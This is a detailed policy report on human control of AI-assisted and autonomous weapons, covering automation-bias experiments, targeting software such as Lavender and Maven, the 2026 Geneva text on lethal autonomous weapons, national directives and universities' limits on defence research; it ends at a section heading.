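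The disagreement matters for deciding who was at fault. If Abraham's sources are right, hurried officers approved strikes they had not properly examined. The later account is that commanders had already decided how much doubt was acceptable, so an officer who followed the rules could approve a wrong target without any automation bias. Logs showing how long officers spent reviewing each target and what evidence they opened could settle much of the disagreement, but none are public.

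The 10% figure concerns whether Lavender had identified the right kind of person, so it leaves out family members and neighbours who died in strikes on people it had identified correctly.

### How long would proper review take?

Software can produce a list of 1,000 possible targets almost instantly, but people have to review it one entry at a time. The table shows how much work that takes, ignoring breaks and handovers.

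| Time per nomination | Total for 1,000 nominations | People needed, each working one eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 125 |

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong. If a 20-second check caught 20 of the mistakes and a 10-minute check caught 90, using the longer check on every nomination would take 161 more hours and catch 70 more mistakes. That is about 2.3 hours per additional mistake caught, which is not much time if each mistake could kill somebody. These catch rates are invented, and a real army would have to measure its own. The longer check might catch no more mistakes than the shorter one if the reviewer only spent the extra time rereading the same label.

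More reviewers are also needed when the software nominates targets faster. If the 1,000 nominations arrived in one hour instead of over a shift, the same 21 people would have about 76 seconds to review each one.

Armies buy this software partly to save staff. The Maven Smart System, for example, combines data from many sensors to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that American units using it needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. In an eight-hour shift, 20 people could spend nearly ten minutes on each of 1,000 nominated targets if they did nothing else. A smaller staff can therefore still review targets carefully, provided the commander doesn't also use the time saved to attack many more of them.

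### Ukraine and Iran

Some drones in Ukraine use automatic terminal guidance, which lets them finish an attack even if jamming cuts the radio link. Unlike an officer who approves a name on a list, the pilot has looked at the target before locking on. But a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, and in that time a pedestrian can walk 25 metres towards the target. If the link has failed, the pilot can neither see the pedestrian nor call off the attack. The pilot's control over the strike therefore depends largely on how far the drone is from the target at lock-on.

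It is less clear how often drones in Ukraine choose their own targets. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) asserts that armed forces are now deploying autonomous weapons there, but names no weapon. A drone whose pilot picks the particular target would not normally count as autonomous. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, published a survey of both sides' AI drones titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Drone technology changes quickly in this war, so both statements could have been right when they were published.

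The best-supported claim about software in the 2026 war against Iran is that it helped set the pace of the attacks. Drawing on a Bloomberg report from March, Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively, and that commanders received in minutes information that used to take hours or days. They consider such software a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time. This evidence does not show how long anyone spent checking a target, or what else they looked at.

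The claims about civilian harm are weaker. Stop Killer Robots refers to reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in Iran, without identifying a strike or explaining what the software contributed. A strike on the wrong building could result from a false identification, an out-of-date map or a commander who accepted the risk. To blame the software, investigators would need to know what it recommended and what the reviewers saw. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* treats a friendly-fire shootdown that year, which killed nobody, as a warning about AI, but the accident alone is not evidence of what caused it.

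### What people do in experiments

Experiments can compare people's decisions with the right answer, which is rarely possible in war. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

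People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a little more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer was often right, so these rates measure how often people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

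In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets did better in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that a cadet followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and a member of the public 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been well tested (8.5% of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%).

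Military education may explain the difference, but the study could not isolate its effect. Members of the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They also got only 52% of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, compared with 77% for the cadets. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but not for everything else that distinguishes people who choose a military career. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, because participants had to give their own answer before seeing the advice.

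The reported rate of distrust is harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust much more common than automation bias. The cadets' figure is 229 of 516 trials, but 516 is about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice, and only about half of that advice was correct. If all 229 were rejections of correct advice, the cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. It seems more likely that the count includes rounds where the advice agreed with a correct first answer and there was nothing to change.

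Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much heavier reliance. In their first experiment, 135 people saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, hear a robot's opinion and decide whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed at random.

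When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

This does not mean that soldiers would reverse most of their decisions. Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce real military procedures, and their participants rated their initial confidence at only 55 out of 100 on average. The participants also could not look at the symbols again, whereas the cadets could compare each aircraft with a guide. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that this explains the gap, but the results fit the idea that people defer most when they cannot check for themselves.

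Adding a person may reassure those involved without improving the decision. In *Putting a human in the loop*, a civilian experiment, letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendation made them more willing to use it and more confident in the results, but it made the results less accurate.

### When the machine is right

Supporters of military automation can point to cases where people performed worse than the machine, such as the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an airliner and killed 290 people despite correct computer data. Kahn and colleagues count this as an example of algorithm aversion, although SIPRI blamed the training and the displays. More automation, or at least a clearer warning from the computer, might have prevented the shootdown.

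The Patriot also did its main job well in 2003. According to the Defense Science Board, the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements were clear successes and the ninth was probably one, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. When many ballistic missiles arrive at once, an operator who insists on checking each one could get people killed. Hawley, despite his criticisms, accepts that defending against such an attack requires a highly automated system because human operators could not keep up.

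Automation can help with slower decisions too. Software doesn't get tired at the end of a night shift, and it could warn an officer about a school that everyone had overlooked. Holbrook's participants would have done better to ignore the robot because its advice was random, but if the advice had been right 95% of the time, following it would have improved their accuracy. A fair test would compare a person working alone, the software working alone and the two together on the same cases.

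That comparison is much easier for missiles than for people. Radar can measure how an incoming missile behaves, and the crew soon learns whether it was real. An officer who approves a strike on a suspected militant may never find out whether the man was one, so the software could make mistakes for months without anyone having a reason to trust it less.

### What could make review work?

Training is the most common proposal, and the evidence for it is encouraging but limited. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit. Medicine is a harder test because its experts have years of practice at the task itself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among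 inexperienced radiologists. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience helped a great deal, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

The content of training matters as well as its length. Patriot crews had mastered their routines, but this did not prepare them for a false track. Hawley wants operators to practise on difficult cases and learn when the system fails. Bode and Watts also support strict training, but argue that it cannot overcome the limits of human attention. The evidence from radiology suggests they are right.

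Independent evidence has better support because it addresses the reason people defer. To check whether the van is carrying a launcher, an officer needs a source the software did not use for its recommendation, such as a second sensor or a person who has seen the van. A second officer looking at the same label adds little. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the extra approval step gave nobody new information about the false track. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that designs prompting people to verify an AI's output independently work best against automation bias, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

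Some designers would also have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment based on this idea, in which 150 people judged whether defendants were guilty. The hypothesis was that people who had already recorded a judgement would be less likely to follow a wrong assessment from the AI. But this step cannot be enough, since Holbrook's participants also answered first and then changed their minds.

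A commander could limit the pace of approvals by capping the number of nominations per reviewer, or by setting a minimum review time for targets that are not about to attack anyone. There is little direct evidence on the effect of such limits. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force allowed batteries to fire only with its specific permission. The batteries shot down no more friendly aircraft because they didn't fire at all, and Hawley says it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came. A limit that suits a planned strike on a building could get people killed in missile defence.

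The authority to refuse has been tested least. Nobody in these experiments had a superior waiting for an answer, a quota to fill or a career at risk. A real officer may have the formal right to reject a target and still learn that frequent refusals are unwelcome. Armies could check whether officers can use that right in practice by recording how often they reject nominations, and by occasionally adding false nominations that a careful reviewer should catch. If officers approved nearly all of the false ones too, their approval of genuine targets would give very little assurance that they had reviewed them carefully.

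## What human control do governments require?

No treaty in force specifies how much human control an attack needs. Armies and arms makers work under national policies, a duty to check new weapons against existing law, and a non-binding text that 128 states agreed on in Geneva in September 2026. All of these call for some human role, but each government decides how large it must be.

### The American directive

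The best-known national policy is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapon designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't say which levels are appropriate. American officials defend this by arguing that a ship under missile attack and a planned strike on a building require different amounts of judgment. The Congressional Research Service stresses that the policy calls for broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. The policy does not ban autonomous weapons.

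A commander can therefore exercise the required judgement hours before a strike. Whether it was enough is a question for the department's own officials.

For some weapons, the directive also requires three senior officials to approve the project before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A similar group reviews the weapon again before the armed forces field it. Among other things, they check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it cannot, it will stop or ask an operator for instructions.

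Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden attack, provided they select only objects as targets
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, on the same condition
- weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against objects

The Phalanx gun on a warship falls under the second exemption. A Harpy would need the senior review. A sentry gun that fired at people without approval would also need it, because the exemption for defending bases covers only firing at objects. The Super aEgis II would need it whichever mode was used, because it has an autonomous mode. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

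The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In late February 2026, OpenAI described its contract with the department, which cited the January 2023 version by date, so that version was evidently still current. A contractor would need to check for later amendments.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a weapon is legal when they study, develop, buy or adopt it. Reviewers usually start by asking whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, or cannot be aimed at a specific military target. If it passes, they consider how the army plans to use it and what restrictions its instructions should contain. A munition that searches for military vehicles might be approved for use in an empty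 desert but not near a town.

Software makes this harder because an update can change what a weapon attacks. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft the Geneva expert group was discussing in December 2025, states would be asked to review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. In September 2026 the group's chair revised the text to call such changes "material", because he thought terms like "substantially" were too ambiguous. Neither version gives a test for when an update is big enough to need review.

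States also review their own weapons and seldom publish the results. The December draft encouraged them to voluntarily share how they conduct reviews, subject to military and commercial secrecy. The treaty binds only its members. South Korea, Russia and China have joined, while the United States and Türkiye have not, though the United States reviews weapons under its own policies.

The draft listed reviews, testing and training as measures states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, asked the group to delete that phrase because the coalition wanted a binding treaty that would require everything on the list.

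### South Korea's position

South Korea expressed wariness about fully autonomous weapons in 2015, but by September 2026 it was among the states most willing to agree on a text. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September session, records its delegate saying that South Korea was generally ready to accept the chair's latest draft as it stood. The delegate would have preferred some points handled differently but urged other states to request only critical changes.

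The following month, South Korea was not among the five states that opposed a UN resolution on negotiations, but it could have either voted in favour or abstained.

South Korea's framework act on AI would not cover a project like those at KAIST, because it exempts systems used only for national defence or security. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption for military uses. Campaigners and a German foundation compared the two laws at an event during the Geneva talks. UNODA listed the event under a title that referred to "Security Exceptions" and "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

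### From principles to a draft

In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. They confirmed that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, but did not specify what anyone must do in a particular attack.

The expert group began to answer that question in 2024. Its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals into a single draft and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings in three years. The draft's central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "context-appropriate" was useful to negotiators because states could disagree about what it implied. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked states whether the law always required human judgement and control while a weapon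 was selecting and engaging its target, or whether people could sometimes exercise them less directly, before the weapon had selected a target.

The phrase is compatible with both answers. The first would make a Harpy unlawful whenever it picked a radar by itself, while the second would let its users comply with the law by choosing the area and the type of radar before launch.

The group officially adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, but delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom of treating a meeting as still on its scheduled date after time has run out.

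### Which weapons does the adopted text cover?

Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do. The December draft had referred to a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts as one if an operator sets the parameters of its targets, or if it damages only objects.

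The description does not depend on a designer's intentions, so a manufacturer could not remove a weapon from the category by marketing it as a surveillance drone.

Before the group adopted the report, the chair also distinguished two ways of limiting a weapon's targets, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. If personnel give it a class of targets and the weapon selects which members of that class to attack, it is a lethal autonomous weapon. The transcript implies that a weapon falls outside this category if it can attack only a "specific group of targets" that personnel have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified.

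A Harpy told to find a type of radar is therefore covered. A missile that a pilot locks onto one vehicle is not, and neither is one that can only be sent against a tank column that staff have already identified, even if software selects which tank to hit. Excluding the second missile is sensible when the column is alone on a road and the missile arrives within minutes. It is harder to defend if the missile arrives much later and refugees have joined the column, because the people who chose the target no longer know who is in it. The ordinary rules of war would still apply to that attack.

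Paragraph 25 also allows governments to change the description or exclude some types of weapon later. The description defines which weapons the group was discussing, and fitting it does not make a weapon unlawful.

### What does the text forbid and require?

The drafts banned the use of any autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, or for some other reason cannot be used lawfully. They also banned attacks on civilians. Both bans repeat existing law.

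Paragraph 32 contains a further ban, more specific to autonomous weapons, on using one if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The ban appears to remain in the final report, because the chair did not list it among his main changes on 3 September and Türkiye, in a statement the next day, cited paragraph 32 as one of the provisions that sound binding.

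The ban in paragraph 32 would probably allow the first hypothetical munition from the discussion of meaningful human control, which searches open water for 20 minutes, because its users could anticipate what it might hit and had limited where it could go. The ban should rule out the second, which searches near a city for six hours, because its users could not know which vehicles would pass or who would be near them. But the text sets no maximum area or time, and the state that launched the munition would be the first to judge whether it had complied.

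The positive requirements are in paragraph 36. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement on 1 September, described four measures in the draft at that point:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person assesses whether the use is lawful
- limits on the scale of an operation, the type of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks
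- a guarantee that only a person can change the weapon's targets and mission
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

The December draft explained some of these measures. A weapon must not significantly change its own mission through learning while it operates. It does not need a radio link for recall if it can destroy or disable itself, so a munition that falls harmlessly into the sea after 20 minutes might satisfy the last measure. This is weaker than the constant ability to override that some scholars demand, but it suits weapons whose links an enemy can jam.

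The chair deleted a paragraph on 3 September, which changed the numbers of the paragraphs after it, so commentary on the July draft may use a different number for the same provision.

### What did the negotiators take out?

Changes made in the last week weakened the text considerably. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists the deletions and says that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought changes, some of them fundamental, "at last minute". The table compares three stages of the text.

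| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use where effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Banned | Banned | Apparently still banned |
| Making, buying, storing or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Included, with wording in dispute | Deleted |
| Restricting use to military objects | Listed as a measure | Deleted | Absent |
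| Ethical considerations | Included | Included | Deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not named | Required | References deleted |
| Wording of the human role | "human judgement and control" | "human judgement and control" | "control and human judgement" |

The chair dropped the paragraph on making and transferring weapons, preferring to leave it for possible future negotiations. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while the weaker "should" might suggest that existing duties were optional. This is a fair drafting reason, but the cut removed the clause that dealt most directly with producing weapons. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons would end up in the wrong hands.

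Human Rights Watch adds that the final version no longer mentions design and development. The December draft had said that states must take its prohibitions and measures into account when designing, developing and using these weapons.

The choice of technical terms matters most for machine learning. An explainable weapon lets its users find out why it attacked a particular truck. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair said the adopted text instead requires that a weapon's use and anticipated effects can be understood. An army could meet that standard by testing how often a weapon hits the wrong kind of vehicle, without being able to explain any particular mistake. Such testing may be enough to plan an attack, but a wrongful strike would be harder to investigate without an explanation.

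The legal standard also narrowed. Earlier drafts required compliance with international law, "in particular" humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch says only humanitarian law remains, while the chair described the standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which might be slightly broader. Either way, the standard would not cover police use of an autonomous weapon in peacetime, although human rights law would still govern it.

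### Is it still human control?

The phrase changed from "human judgement and control", in which "human" described both nouns, to "control and human judgement", in which it directly precedes only "judgement". Türkiye used the new order in its statement before adoption, and the chair used it when he presented the report afterwards. Human Rights Watch had urged states to keep "human" linked to both nouns.

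A government looking for a loophole could argue that software may supply the control while a person supplies the judgement. For example, an automatic boundary that keeps a weapon within its area is a form of control that no human operates during the attack. But the surrounding text counts against this reading. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate said the country preferred the original wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The draft of 3 September also referred to a responsible human chain of command and control, which Armenia welcomed.

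The report still calls for humans to exercise control, but less plainly than the December draft did. The change probably matters more for future negotiations than for current weapons, because a state that never wanted to accept the term "human control" can now quote an agreed text whose main phrase does not contain it.

The United States had reason to want such wording. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March the American delegation refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella campaigns for a ban and is critical of the American position, but the proposal fits the Pentagon's directive, which also refers to judgment. "Good faith" would shift attention from what a commander could control to whether the commander was sincere. An officer who honestly trusted a badly tested weapon might meet that standard. Many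 delegations rejected the proposal as too weak.

### What the Red Cross wants to add

The ICRC thought the July draft was a strong enough basis for negotiations, but it wanted two further rules. It proposed banning the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. The ban would rule out a sentry gun that fires at human shapes without approval, even in the Korean demilitarized zone. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles would remain lawful, and so might a munition that recognises tanks, even though tanks have people inside.

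Part of the ICRC's reasoning is that police and border guards could acquire autonomous weapons that armies had developed to attack people, and use them outside war. Human rights law lets officers use force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary, and an autonomous weapon is unlikely to be able to judge whether those conditions are met.

The ICRC also wanted states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, a limit that earlier drafts had included. Under this limit, an autonomous weapon could not search for a civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed, though an army could still attack the bus with a weapon that a person aimed.

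Both rules would go beyond existing law, which allows attacks on enemy soldiers and on civilian objects while they serve a military purpose. The ICRC acknowledges this and argues that a text which only repeats current law would leave out important safeguards. A government that considers current law sufficient has a reason to refuse the rules because they go further. The rules would have a practical advantage, because testers can often establish whether a target profile matches people more easily than whether a commander exercised enough judgement.

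### What governments think they agreed to

Türkiye explained its reading of the text in the most detail. In its view, paragraphs that say "must" only reflect duties each state already has, and these duties differ because Türkiye and some other states never joined Additional Protocol I. It also said that accepting these paragraphs did not mean recognising them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

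Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement set no new standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. It said the rule on mission parameters still lets weapons act autonomously, including to navigate or protect themselves, within limits a person authorised earlier. Self-protection could be a large exception if it lets a weapon fire at whoever threatens it. Türkiye also said that nothing in the report restricts legitimate research, development or industry, or obliges anyone to share source code or training data.

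One state's reading does not bind the others, but it shows why consensus on the wording may mean little in practice. Governments could accept the same paragraph whether or not they share that reading.

Russia welcomed the report at the September preparatory meeting. Russia agrees that human control is important for obeying the law, but wants each state to choose the form of control. It sees no convincing case for new bans or restrictions, and claims that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Outsiders would find it very hard to enforce a duty whose form each state chooses.

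The United States also opposes binding international rules. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia favour national guidelines, and that the United States sought flexibility on human judgement even in the non-binding text.

China sounded more open at the same meeting, where it supported developing rules for new technology within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. But a 2022 Chinese working paper had described unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly, as lethal systems that humans cannot stop, that kill indiscriminately and that evolve beyond expectations. Almost any weapon with an off switch would fall outside that description, so a ban based on it would restrict militaries little.

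By contrast, Austria wanted negotiations to start immediately. Its delegate warned that another mandate limited to deliberation would not resolve the issues the group had failed to resolve in its last week.

### The votes and the November conference

Support for negotiations grew quickly in 2026. Varella counted over 40 states in favour at the start of the March session and over 70 by the end, after a group of African states joined. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 CCW members. Those 70 are about 55% of the CCW's membership, which is enough to win a majority vote, but the CCW needs consensus.

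The General Assembly votes on such matters, but its resolutions on them do not bind states. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), adopted on 1 December 2025, asked the Geneva group to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly's disarmament committee went further in October 2026 and called for negotiations, with 163 states in favour. The five against were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The vote shows broad political support for rules, but the opponents include two of the largest military powers.

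The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. A majority wanted a binding agreement, but some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate" in the expert group's mandate. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said participants had settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reported that the group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

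The group's new mandate requires it to work on the instrument itself, not only on its possible elements as before. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding outcome was still possible, although the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the mandate does not rule out binding rules but commits no state to accept them. If the final decision still requires consensus, one state could prevent the instrument from becoming binding, even after helping to write it.

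### What can a developer infer?

These texts rarely state directly which engineering work they forbid at universities and companies, because they are addressed to governments and deal mainly with the use of weapons. The table applies them to five invented projects.

| Project | Adopted Geneva text | US directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software that tracks vehicles in video | Does not treat software alone as a weapon | Tests it as part of any weapon that uses it |
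| Software that ranks targets for an officer to choose from | Outside the description if a person selects each target | No senior review if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| A munition that searches for warship radars | Inside the description; lawful if its users can limit its effects | Senior review required |
| A gun that fires at people without approval | Inside the description; no specific ban | Senior review required |
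| A munition that learns new kinds of target in flight | Conflicts with the rule that only a person may change its mission | Senior review required, and approval looks unlikely |

The engineer can infer that some products would have no lawful use. If nobody can predict or limit what a munition will attack, a state that obeys the rules cannot use it, so there is little reason to build one for that state. A serious buyer will also need test results for its legal review. At the March session in Geneva, SIPRI presented research on military purchasing, the stage at which buyers specify how people must interact with a weapon. Most engineers will encounter requirements for human control in contracts long before they encounter them in a treaty.

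The engineer cannot infer that the Geneva text forbids research or development, because the negotiators deleted the passages that came closest to doing so, and Türkiye recorded its view that legitimate research remains free. Government approval also does not prove that a project keeps humans in control. The US directive permits fully autonomous weapons after review, and the Geneva text permits them within limits that each state interprets for itself.

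KAIST's 2018 promise covers more than the Geneva text in one respect, because it applies to the university's research before any weapon exists. But the text is little help in interpreting the promise. The UN drafts list recall links, maximum search areas and human selection of each target as subjects, but don't say whether meaningful human control requires any of them.

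## How do universities set limits on defence research?

The text that governments adopted in Geneva does not restrict research, so a university that does not want to contribute to autonomous weapons has to write its own rules. It can choose from six main tools.

| Tool | Who decides | What it covers | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil clause | The university in its statutes, or a state parliament | Research with a military purpose | The university can refuse or end the contract; other penalties depend on its rules |
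| Ban on classified work | The university | Projects that need security clearance or produce secret results | The university can end the project but cannot release the secrets |
| Ethics review | A committee, project by project | Whatever risks its rules tell it to consider | The committee can withhold or withdraw approval |
| Contract condition | The university and its partner together | Uses that the contract names | The university can sue or leave, if it finds out |
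| Publication right | The funder and the university, in the grant terms | The researchers' freedom to publish | The university can contest the restriction or give up the grant |
| Right to decline | Each researcher | That person's own work | The researcher can complain if the university punishes a refusal |

### Civil clauses

A civil clause commits a university to research only for civilian or peaceful purposes, and the choice of word can affect which projects are allowed. If an army pays engineers to build a robot that clears mines, the customer is military, but many people would call the purpose peaceful.

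The University of Bremen adopted the first German clause in 1986. *Conflicted intelligence* (Beck, Beenes and Kayser, 2020), a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, counted some 20 German universities with a clause. Goessner (2025), a critic of military influence on education, puts the number at about 70 universities and colleges. Including smaller colleges may explain part of the difference.

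A clause works best before a project starts, because the university normally signs the research contract and can refuse to. It works less well on dual-use research. If a transport ministry pays for software that tracks cyclists through traffic, the project has a civilian purpose, even though the same software could later track soldiers.

Some German states have put civil clauses into their higher education laws. Such a clause binds every university in the state, but a later parliament can repeal it. North Rhine-Westphalia abolished its clause in July 2019 despite protests from many groups, as Beck and colleagues note.

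### Bavaria's law against civil clauses

Bavaria went further and prohibited civil clauses. Under a law of 23 July 2024, its universities may not restrict research to civilian uses, and research results may also be used for the military purposes of Germany or its NATO allies. Under the same law, universities should cooperate with the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, and must do so if the state's science ministry finds, at the Bundeswehr's request, that national security requires it. According to Goessner, no Bavarian university had a civil clause at the time, so the law only prevented future ones.

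Opponents challenged the law at Bavaria's constitutional court, which ruled in March 2026. The Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026) struck down the obligation to cooperate, mainly because only the federal parliament may legislate on defence. The education union GEW, in *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026), called this an important partial success for the 200 plaintiffs. But the court left in place the general instruction that universities "should" cooperate. Its main objection also would not apply to a similar obligation in federal law, though such a law would still have to respect academic freedom.

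The ban on civil clauses also survived. The court dismissed the challenge to it as inadmissible, but explained that academic freedom would not have helped the plaintiffs because a university can't claim it for a rule that limits its own researchers. Civil clauses stop some researchers from doing military work they have chosen. Banning the clauses gives those researchers more freedom and doesn't require anyone to do military research.

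The court left open whether the state had violated any separate right that Bavarian universities may have to govern themselves, because only a university could make that complaint and none had joined the case. The state government argued that the law forbids only a total exclusion of military research. If that is correct, a Bavarian university could probably still refuse to work on autonomous weapons while accepting other defence projects. No court has ruled on such a partial ban, which would resemble KAIST's promise more than Bremen's clause.

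### Why ethics boards miss weapons work

Most universities have research ethics boards, but these were set up to protect the people who take part in studies. Suppose a team tests tracking software on videos of volunteers walking around a car park. The board will ask whether the volunteers consented, whether they could withdraw and how the team stores the footage. It will probably not ask whether a munition might later use the software to follow somebody, because that person is not taking part in the study.

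Under federal rules, American review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge as research risks. The reason is that a board required to predict every use of a discovery could block almost anything, and its members may know a lot about medicine but nothing about weapons. A board's approval therefore shows little about a project's possible use in weapons. If a team uses only simulated footage, the board might never see the project.

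The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, called in its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) for each university to review proposals that might serve military security research. Reviewers would consider the aims, methods and possible applications, and judge whether the work was technically and ethically appropriate. For a proposal to develop tracking software, they might ask who will receive the code, what the funder builds, and whether the team will train the software on pictures of military vehicles.

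Such a review needs a rule to apply as well as questions to ask. The KAIST code that Beck and colleagues reprint includes the line "AI in any events should not injure people". Read literally, this would rule out any AI weapon. But the code is a set of instructions for AI systems and does not appoint anyone to apply that line to a research contract.

### Secrecy and the right to publish

A ban on classified work allows a university to accept military money without letting the military hide the results. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) keeps its high-security defence research centre, the Lincoln Laboratory, physically separate from its campus. 東洋経済オンライン's *研究の自由と透明性は保てるのか*, a column in a Japanese business magazine, traces the laboratory to MIT's wartime radar research and dates its founding to 1951.

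This arrangement protects students and staff on campus from secrecy, but it does not keep MIT from working on autonomous military systems. Beck and colleagues report that the laboratory has a 17,000-square-foot indoor facility for testing autonomous systems that operate on land, in the air and under water. Even a university that banned classified work everywhere could develop a tracking system for an arms company, provided it could publish the results.

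Publication rights have the same weakness. They stop a funder from suppressing a paper and let outsiders see what a laboratory is doing, but they also give an arms company free access to the method. In 2017, the Science Council demanded unrestricted publication while warning that military users might divert results against the scientists' intentions. Both positions are reasonable, but a university cannot fully satisfy both because it cannot control how others use a published method.

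### Japan since 2017

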